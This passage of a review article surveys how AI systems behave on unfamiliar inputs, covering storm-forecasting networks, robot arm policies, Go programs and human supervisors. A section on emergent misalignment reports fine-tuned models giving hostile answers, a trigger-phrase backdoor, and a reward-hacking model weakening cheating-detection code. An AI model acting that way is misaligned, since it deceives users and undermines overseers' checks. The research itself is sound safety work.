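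The AI models predicted the location of most storms more accurately than the physics-based ensemble. FGN did so for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score, and a version of GenCast adapted for daily use did so for 78%. In the earlier years the shares were lower, at 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

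The AI models did less well on storm strength. FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak for roughly the first half of the forecast period, whereas the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI ensembles also tended to have too little spread. But these faults need not come from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so a network that learned accurately from it would also predict winds that are too weak. The strength of the AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data.

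The models did reproduce the tendency of wind to strengthen as pressure falls. In 2025 the rank correlation between storms' lowest pressure and strongest wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. This is a looser requirement than the balance of forces that FourCastNet broke, because it concerns only how the storms rank on these two extremes, not the winds at each distance from the centre.

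Strong cyclones were not withheld from these models' training, so their success is consistent with that of the fully trained FourCastNet, which also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so their test does not measure false alarms.

### A generator that went beyond its data

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* describes StormGen, a network that produced extremes beyond those in its training set (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026). From a few hours of rainfall and a description of the desired storm, such as its length and peak intensity, it generates many possible continuations. The data were hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, which a weather model produced using observations.

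Before training, the team removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the opening rainfall of each removed storm, along with a general setting for extreme storms based only on the training data, and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical removed storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. That share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

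For Hurricane Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave the model one hour of rainfall from around landfall and generated 64 continuations. The continuations had a median rainfall of 268 mm over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The reference value of 168 mm was within the generated range, but the median was 60% too high, so the abstract's claim that the model "successfully reconstructed" the catchment totals is generous.

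StormGen tends to make storms longer and wetter than real ones, which would by itself push some continuations past the boundary. Reaching the removed region therefore does not prove that the network learned how extreme storms develop. The team also did not train a second StormGen with the 96 removed windows included, which would have shown how much removing them hurt performance.

### Comparing the weather studies

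| Study | Were the test extremes absent from training? | What the model was compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, for the models without strong cyclones | The same network trained with them | Forecast how a storm's strength changes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly, but only relative to local monthly records | One physics-based forecast | Forecast a single value |
| Wessel and colleagues | Uncertain | A physics-based ensemble | Give probabilities |
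| Chalumeau and colleagues | No | A physics-based ensemble | Give probabilities |
| Tsao and colleagues | Yes | Relocated real storms in other tests, but no StormGen trained with the removed windows | Generate storms of a requested kind |

The cyclone experiment is the only one of the five that included a matched comparison and in which the extreme cases were certainly absent from training, so it is the best evidence of how missing examples affect a model. It used an older network that makes single forecasts rather than probabilistic ones. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data, but none of these studies trained a probabilistic forecasting model without the extremes and then tested it on them.

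StormGen comes closest, but its task was easier than forecasting in one respect. Its users had already asked for an extreme storm, and it only needed some of its storms to resemble the one withheld from training. A forecaster has to recognise from the conditions alone that an extreme storm is coming. StormGen's surplus of heavy rain would be less of a problem for an engineer testing a flood barrier against rare scenarios than for someone deciding whether to evacuate a city.

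### Gradual and abrupt decline in image recognition

Image researchers have usually tested the same network on different pictures, either by altering existing test pictures or by collecting new ones under different conditions. ObjectNet, which D'Amour and colleagues used, is a newly collected set.

Altered pictures are useful because researchers can increase the change in small steps. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) tested five standard networks on 1,000 photographs under ten kinds of alteration, such as blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, each at ten strengths. The networks are now old, so their absolute accuracy matters less than how it declined as the alterations grew stronger.

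Accuracy often fell gradually, though it dropped more suddenly for some alterations. With one common kind of blur, it fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small covered patches, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. The best network depended on the alteration. Two networks were comparatively accurate under changes in brightness, and two others under noise. Lohn concludes that networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests, if "brittle" means working well up to some limit and then failing.

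Each photograph has some level of blur at which the network's answer changes from right to wrong. That level differs between photographs, so the average over 1,000 of them falls smoothly even if the network fails abruptly on each one. A controller processes one scene at a time, so its output can change abruptly even when a test report shows a smooth curve.

The weather results also show that accuracy can appear to decline gradually even when a forecast has stopped at a ceiling. The error grows in proportion to how far the real event exceeds that ceiling. The cyclone models trained without strong storms had a small error just past 988 hPa and a large one at Category 5, although their forecasts had largely stopped responding to storm strength near the limit.

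These image tests also cover only changes that engineers can make gradually, such as thickening the fog in a picture. There is no comparable scale from bicycles to electric scooters.

### Do very large data collections solve the problem?

Training a bigger network on a much larger collection of images usually improves results on altered images, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated photographs. The network may have learned features that carry over to conditions it has never seen, or the larger collection may have contained those conditions, and a higher test score is not enough to tell which.

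Speech recognition offers an early example of how hard it can be to tell whether test inputs are unlike the training data. Lohn reports results for Deep Speech 2, a system that converts speech to text. On one set of clearly read news text, the system got 3.1% of words wrong and people got 5.0% wrong. With Indian accents, the system got 22.9% wrong and people got 22.2% wrong. With real background noise, the figures were 21.6% and 11.8%. These results may not show a gradual decline on unfamiliar speech because, as Lohn points out, the training data may have included similar accents, and the developers had added artificial noise that may have matched one of the noisy test sets.

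Developers who train on altered images deliberately widen the training distribution until it includes the test conditions. This helps anyone who will meet those conditions, but it does not show how the network will handle a different change. Lohn notes that training against one kind of alteration can make a network worse at handling others.

Withholding cases from training can also separate the two explanations for large collections. Researchers would remove every pixelated picture, retrain, and see how much of the gain remained. With weather data, they can find the cases to remove by checking a pressure value in each sample. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images has no such measurement for most properties, so researchers would need another classifier to find the pictures, and it would miss some. Even if they removed every pixelated picture, related material such as blurred pictures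 or low-quality video frames could remain and help the model, just as strong cyclones in one ocean helped with forecasts in another. The result would depend on how broadly the researchers had defined the class.

### Feedback and real frequencies

FourCastNet takes 20 steps to make a five-day forecast, and each step uses the output of the one before, so its errors can accumulate. But the forecast does not change the storm, and the next forecast starts from new observations. A lane-keeping system's errors affect its next inputs, so researchers could measure how much withholding bends from its training data harms its driving only by letting the retrained system drive.

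A withholding experiment also measures the error rate on the removed class, but not how often that class occurs. For example, a driving controller that fails on half of all scenes of a certain kind will fail once every 20,000 hours if it encounters such a scene every 10,000 hours, but once every 200 hours if it encounters one every 100 hours. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, so engineers have to estimate the frequency from records of actual use.

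Researchers can withhold only classes they can define. Sun and colleagues could remove strong cyclones because meteorologists already knew about them and could measure their strength. No team could have tested a detector this way on electric scooters before anyone had thought of them.

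## Experiments with robots, game-playing agents and language models in unfamiliar settings

A robot arm's movements affect its next inputs, so researchers test its control policy by letting it act. In a simulator, they can run thousands of tests, changing one condition and keeping the rest fixed. Many recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written command and output the movements of a robot arm. Developers usually train such a model on broad data and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples of the task.

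### One change at a time

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket, on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven conditions separately and tested ten publicly available models. The table gives the success rates of three of these models.

| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
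|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Background textures | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 59% |
| Wording of the command | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 34% |
| Image noise | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37% | 7% | 50% |

Changes in geometry generally hurt performance more than changes in lighting or background. Some changes doubled the camera's distance from the scene, which is large by most standards, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest.

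The researchers moved only the external camera, so a model with a second camera on the robot's wrist kept one familiar view. With the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 17% of the time. With a new starting pose, the version without the wrist camera did slightly better.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. Suppose one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 60%. If the two do not interact, 48% should remain when both occur. The model consistently did worse than this, so tests that vary one factor at a time overestimate how well it would do in a kitchen where the light, the camera and the starting pose all differ from training.

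### Memorised positions and ignored commands

Rewording the command had the second-smallest average effect of the seven changes. Fei and colleagues investigated why and found that OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored the command. When they deleted it, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks, which involve different objects, and much worse only on long tasks with several steps. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

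This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. If a scene always comes with the same command in training, the command adds no information, so a policy can ignore it without raising its training error.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found a similar reliance on position. LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, the robot arm reached for where the object had been in training. It also made the grasping motion when they removed the object, and followed nearly the same path when they replaced the command with random letters.

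The paper's abstract states that performance "collapses to 0.0%", but this is true of only some models and conditions. When objects were in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on one group of tasks, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The paper also contains conflicting accounts of how the models handled paraphrased commands, so its evidence about position is stronger than its evidence about wording.

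Further training does not necessarily help a robot policy adapt to a changed setting. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a policy that did well on its five original tasks but failed every trial of all five when two objects swapped places. The policy still failed every trial after further training by trial and error.

### Newer models

Average scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen. The best of the ten models originally tested reached about 70% across the benchmark's 10,030 test variants. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for the model it introduces.

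Average scores have risen, but the gains are uneven across types of change. The *ΔWAM* model succeeded 96% of the time from new starting poses, but only 61% with a moved camera and 58% with a new object layout. On layout it did worse than OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 74% on the same benchmark a year earlier. By contrast, a model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored only 61% on new starting poses but more than 94% on lighting and backgrounds. The *ΔWAM* figures come from the developers' own tests.

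Policies may handle changes in lighting more easily because developers commonly alter the brightness and colour of their training images. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) offers this explanation for the π models, whose performance in simulation barely changed with the light but declined as the arm started further from its usual pose. In *RoboLab* (2026), several policies kept success rates of 90 to 100% through a 500-fold change in light intensity, but usually needed the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. A wrist camera had protected OpenVLA-OFT from changes outside, but a policy can also come to depend heavily on that camera. Covering it cut π0.5's success rate to 2% in *MolmoSpaces*.

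Two policies that perform similarly in familiar conditions can also perform very differently in new ones. *MVG-WAM* (2026) compares two policies trained on the same 2,500 demonstrations in tidy simulated scenes. They succeeded 72.6% and 69.8% of the time in tidy test scenes, but only 29.2% and 1.3% of the time in scenes with randomised conditions. D'Amour and colleagues had found such differences between copies of one design. These two policies differ in design, but their scores in tidy scenes likewise gave little indication of the later gap.

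### Trials on real robots

Simulators simplify contact, friction and camera images, so a policy may fail in simulation but not on a real table, or the reverse. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, ran 1,800 real trials at the Toyota Research Institute and many more in simulation. The real trials were blind, so the people running the robot did not know which policy was controlling it.

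The team compared policies trained from scratch on a single task with policies that had first learned from about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations. In simulation, the broadly trained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under distribution shift. On real robots the counts were 2 of 3 and 2 of 5, too few tasks to show a trend. Broad training reduced the harm from unfamiliar conditions, but success still fell on most tasks. It also introduced a failure under ordinary conditions, where the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down. The team tested only one trained copy of each policy, so its error bars do not include any variation between training runs.

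Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let testers at seven universities choose their own scenes and commands. Testers compared two policies at a time in the same scene, without being told which they were, and the project collected 4,284 runs of seven policies. The policies coped with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were more reliable at picking up and placing objects than at using tools, handling cloth, aligning parts precisely or following several steps, and some stopped moving partway through a task.

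The policies' tolerance of new viewpoints contrasts with the LIBERO results, probably because they learned from DROID, a large collection of real recordings from varied settings. The free choice of scenes makes *RoboArena* more like actual use but prevents anyone from isolating the effect of a single condition. Some of the researchers behind *RoboArena* also helped build the policy that performed best, though the blind comparisons reduce this conflict of interest.

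Clutter can still cause a robot's policy to fail on a real table. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that its own policy completed 94 of 162 trials in two cluttered scenes, while an older one completed 9.

### More places or more demonstrations

If a policy fails in new places, its developers can either record more demonstrations where they already work or record fewer in each of many places. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that they could easily carry from room to room.

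For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, the team trained policies on up to 32 environments, each with a different object. Testers scored each policy between 0 and 1 in environments and with objects absent from training. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law in the number $X$ of environment-object pairs:

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

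Some repeated demonstrations in the same environment are useful, but further ones soon add much less than a demonstration in a new environment. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, the score levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Varying the objects within each environment also made little difference once there were 16 environments.

The team trained policies for four tasks, using 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each. The policies succeeded between 85% and 92.5% of the time in eight new environments. Four people collected all the data for two of the tasks in an afternoon.

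Getting much beyond 90% would take far more variety. The fitted curve for the mouse task predicts that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 pairs, compared with the score of 0.933 at 32 pairs. This suggests that halving the gap to a perfect score takes nearly four times as many pairs. The prediction extends a line through six points to 37 times the largest number tested, and it assumes that more pairs could eliminate all of the error.

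Tests in eight environments also can't show that such a policy works in "any" new environment. Even if a policy had done well in all eight, and they were a random sample, it could still fail in up to 31% of environments (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). The four tasks were short, each policy could do only one of them, and the new objects came from the same categories as the old ones.

### Robots in unseen homes

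The company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms, in three real homes absent from the training data. According to the paper *π0.5* (2025), that data included about 400 hours of household work by such robots in about 100 homes, along with recordings from other robots and images and text from the web. In the new homes, the robot put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, in tasks lasting about two to five minutes.

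Physical Intelligence chose the tasks and scored the results itself, with ten trials per task. The scores gave credit for partial progress, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50%. The trials are good evidence that the robot can do useful work in a home absent from its training data, but three homes are too few to estimate how often it would fail in homes generally. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats reliability as a separate problem from capability and develops failure detectors.

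The company varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104, kept the amount of data equal, and tested the models in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This comparison resembles the matched controls in the cyclone experiment and suggests that variety had closed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes for these tasks. A model trained without the data from other sources did significantly worse, even when it had trained on the test homes.

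Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) claim similar results in *Robot Utility Models*, with an average success rate of about 90% in unseen settings on simple tasks such as opening doors and drawers. Here too, the developers measured the success rate themselves.

The π0.5 design worked in new kitchens but did badly when Zhou and colleagues moved objects on a simulated table. The version they tested had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where object positions barely vary. This narrow fine-tuning may have made it rely on memorised positions, but the simulated arm and the household robot differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

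### Randomised simulation

Developers can also create variety in software through domain randomisation, which changes a simulator's settings, such as friction, object size and camera position, from run to run. They hope the real world will resemble some of the simulated ones. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their algorithm began with a single simulated environment and widened the range of each setting as the policy improved. A standard program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers.

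The policy transferred to a real hand and could keep working when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two of its fingers together, though it had seen neither in training. But it solved cubes that needed 15 turns only 60% of the time, and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, only 20% of the time. If every turn were equally risky, a 60% success rate over 15 turns would mean that each turn succeeded about 97% of the time. Randomisation had made individual movements fairly reliable, but long sequences of them still often failed.

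Fei and colleagues tried randomisation on LIBERO by fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs from their own system for varying scenes. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% from new starting poses. They describe the test conditions as unseen, but their system generated the same kinds of variation for training and testing, so the gain may not extend to other changes.

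### Competent behaviour with the wrong result

The simulated arm moves as skilfully as before when it fetches soup instead of tomato sauce. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) isolated this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens actions that lead to a reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and is rewarded for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level.

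In the test levels, the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, touching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the rewards could not determine which one the agent would learn to seek.

Langosco and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end of the level without the coin, because a single score would have combined two very different failures. When they moved the coin away from the end in a small share of the training levels, the agent ran past it less often. Adding a few of these levels helped more than adding many more of the usual kind.

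The name "goal misgeneralization" is questionable, because "always move right" describes the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. In another game from the same study, agents needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful in the test, the agents collected many more than they could use. This could also be a habit rather than a goal. Either way, the practical safety problem is that a competent system can carry the wrong action through to the end, while an incompetent one often stops or fails visibly.

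### Go programs and positions that self-play missed

Go programs such as KataGo learn by playing millions of games against themselves and play far better than any person. Their own moves determine which positions enter their training data, so the data can leave out positions that neither side would normally create.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The opponent won more than 90% of its games against KataGo, although it played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. It steered the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudged, and other strong programs had the same weakness. A skilled human player learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

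KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy and two others: training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. The retrained programs resisted the original attack much better, but newly trained attackers still beat each version in most games, usually with variations on the same kind of position. Adding examples had corrected particular cases more than the underlying misjudgement.

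These results show that a system can play at an extremely high level on average and still play badly in positions that an opponent can reach on purpose. Such positions are very rare in ordinary play, and the results do not measure how often KataGo fails there. A language model open to the public has many more opponents of this kind than a driving controller does.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests AI systems on unfamiliar environments more directly, using a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the test games, which the foundation keeps private.

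When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a second result from the same day, 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each observation to a model, manages the record of earlier moves and returns the chosen action. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models to allow a fair comparison. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier in the game.

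The 37-point gap therefore reflects a change in the surrounding software, not progress in the model. A player that loses track of what it has tried will keep repeating failed experiments, so better record-keeping could reveal an ability that does not show up with the standard harness. The features might also suit this type of game particularly well. Running both harnesses on a new kind of unfamiliar task would help separate these explanations. In either case, the score measures the model and harness together, so it may not apply to the same model with a different harness.

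The large rise in scores since March shows that current models can learn unfamiliar games, but it is less clear how unfamiliar the games still are. Each test game is new to the model, but developers have had six months to study the public examples and could train on games of the same type. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether models have become better at learning in new environments or more familiar with this type of game.

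### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments described so far, the input was unfamiliar because someone had changed the setting. Training a language model can also change its behaviour on ordinary questions unrelated to that training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it in *Emergent Misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with programming and receives code with a security flaw and no mention of it. They removed examples that referred openly to security. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers.

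Models fine-tuned on two comparison datasets did not change in this way. One dataset contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but almost never without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have thought the model was normal.

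*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect with other data, namely bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the networks. They found patterns of internal activity resembling those for morally questionable characters in the model's earlier training text. Strengthening one such pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. They argue that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a broad pattern the model already has, which then affects its answers on many other subjects. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred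 good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 6% of the time on a wider set of questions, compared with 20% on the selected ones. An open model they tested reached only about 5% on the selected questions. Another language model judged the answers. The training sets were deliberately made up entirely of bad examples, so the results do not show that a few mistakes in an otherwise good set would have the same effect.

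Most of these tests measured what a model wrote, which may differ from what it would do as an agent. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested actions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing how to cheat on programming tests, and it then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When they later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it weakened the code in about 12% of attempts. The setting was still artificial, but learning one kind of harmful action had led the model to another.

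### What broad pretraining does to the unseen region

Broad pretraining improves behaviour in many unfamiliar settings because it can supply knowledge that the task data lacks. On the water-pouring task, Lin and colleagues' policy scored 0.90 in new environments when its image network had been pretrained on a large collection of pictures. It scored 0.03 when the same network started from random weights and learned only from the demonstrations. Physical Intelligence found that removing web data from π0.5's training made it significantly worse at handling kinds of object absent from its robot recordings.

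It also makes the remaining gaps harder to find. A team that trains a policy from scratch on its own recordings can list the rooms, objects and camera positions in them, and expect trouble with anything not on the list. Nobody can make such a list for billions of web pages and images, and the developers of later models often lack access to the data. Even a complete list would be an imperfect guide, because what a model retains depends on its later training. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, had learned from text but still ignored commands after training on LIBERO.

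A narrow policy's training set shows at least roughly where to test it, but tests of a fine-tuned general model have to go well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. A curator who read all 6,000 of Betley's programming examples could have found the security flaws, but would have had little reason to check how the model answers someone who says they are bored.

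## Experiments on people who supervise a model given unfamiliar inputs

Many safety plans rely on a person to watch a learned system and step in when it goes wrong. On an unfamiliar input, that person may misunderstand the system in three ways, which researchers can measure separately. First, the person may not notice that the input differs from the training data, for example when a car with a learned lane keeper enters a road where fresh snow hides the lines. Researchers can test for this by mixing familiar and unfamiliar cases and checking whether people treat them differently.

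A driver who does notice the snow may still be unable to predict whether the car will follow the ruts, the kerb or neither. Researchers can measure how well people predict a model's behaviour by asking them to guess its output before they see it. If the car drifts off the road, its engineers may be unable to explain why. Researchers can test how well people diagnose such failures by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether they find it.

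### Ironies of automation and automation surprises

The concern that good automation can make its supervisors worse at their job predates modern neural networks. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate tasks in industrial plants and aircraft partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator to watch for faults and take over in an emergency. The operator's skills fade without practice, and people struggle to watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

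Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Suppose someone drives 300 hours a year. If the car needs help every 50 hours, the driver gets six chances to practise each year. If improvements reduce that to once every 5,000 hours, the driver gets one chance in about 17 years.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes a related effect with a formal model in which people may make less effort as an AI system becomes more accurate, so the better system can give worse results overall. For example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and an attentive reviewer catches 60% of its errors, 4% of cases remain wrong. If a better system is wrong 5% of the time but a less attentive reviewer catches only 10% of its errors, 4.5% remain wrong.

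Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied "automation surprises" in aircraft cockpits, in which the automation does something the pilots did not expect. Many involve modes, which are settings that change what a command does. On early Airbus A320s, one dial set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode, so the digits 33 could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, descending at 3,300 feet per minute is about four times as steep. Investigators considered confusing the two a likely cause of a crash near Strasbourg in 1992.

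This research was about automation that engineers wrote by hand, and not all of it carries over to learned controllers. Pilots can study a list of modes, and a display can show which one is active. A learned lane keeper has no such list, so its drivers can't use either remedy in the same form. Bainbridge's points about practice and vigilance are more likely to apply to learned systems, because they depend on how rarely a person has to act.

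### Telling unfamiliar cases apart

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people adjust an AI system's predictions differently on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Ideally, people would make larger corrections on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model's estimates are 10 too low on familiar cases and 50 too low on unfamiliar ones. Someone who adds 30 every time will be wrong by 20 on both.

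Participants in the online experiment made this kind of mistake. Those who saw both kinds of case gave answers that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than the answers of those who saw only one kind. People were therefore much better at correcting the model when they did not have to change their corrections from case to case. In actual use, the two kinds are mixed, and unfamiliar cases may be too rare for people to learn from.

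The researchers then added a warning when a case had values unlike the training data, and an endorsement when its values were typical. According to *Warnings and Endorsements*, the warning reduced the deviation from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, answers would still be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as in the groups that saw one kind of case. The messages also helped when values were only slightly outside the training range.

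A simple message produced these large improvements, but the message has to be correct. Software can easily check whether a number lies outside its recorded range, while there is no equally simple check for a camera image. The National Academies warn that automatic novelty detection is never perfect.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a graded score instead of a warning. Participants used health models that worked from images, audio or motion data, and saw a score for how well each input suited the model. The score helped them decide when to trust the output, but high scores affected them more than low ones. Such scores may therefore reassure people more effectively than they alert them.

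Participants also learned to recognise some suitable inputs themselves. The overlap between the inputs they selected and those with high scores was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion data. This measure divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one, so two sets of seven that share six items would score 0.75. Overlap was highest for images, which people find easier to interpret than motion data.

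### Trust learned on familiar cases

When nothing warns people that an input is unfamiliar, they have to judge the model by its past performance. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy they observed in use. Neither figure is a good guide to unfamiliar inputs if it is based almost entirely on familiar ones.

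People often don't find out whether a model was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people rely on models in this situation. People relied more on a model if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. A driver who did the same would come to trust a lane-keeping system because it steers as they would on clear roads, although this agreement gives no evidence of how it will steer in snow.

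People may also follow a model when they would have done better alone. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested 175 adults and found that they trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks that people mostly get right. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse too.

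### Confidence displays

A network can be highly confident far from its training data, as Hein and colleagues showed, so displaying its confidence may not alert people to its errors. People may also misread an accurate display of uncertainty. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), participants saw a range of possible values and how likely each was according to the model. Their answers moved closer to the model's prediction whether the range was narrow or wide, even though a wide range meant that the prediction was less certain. Seeing any range seems to have made the model more persuasive. The effect may depend on how much people know about the subject and about machine learning.

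Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, used darker colours to show higher confidence and compared classifiers of different accuracy. Showing confidence raised the joint accuracy of person and classifier when the classifier was better than people, but lowered it when the classifier was worse. A model may be better than its supervisor on familiar inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones, so a display that helps in tests on familiar inputs could lower joint accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

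In an experiment with loan specialists, Hoong and colleagues found that a simplified risk signal led to better decisions than either the full risk score or no AI help. The experiment did not concern unfamiliar applicants, but it suggests testing a simple warning before trying a detailed display.

### People and models on the same cases

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared people, models and the two together on three tasks. The first was to predict whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial, the second was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the third was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers trained simple models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and on biographies of at least 281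 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided into six groups. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the model. The other five groups practised on five or six examples with explanations, and three of those groups also saw the model's predictions and explanations during the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people who had no help and for the model alone.

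| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

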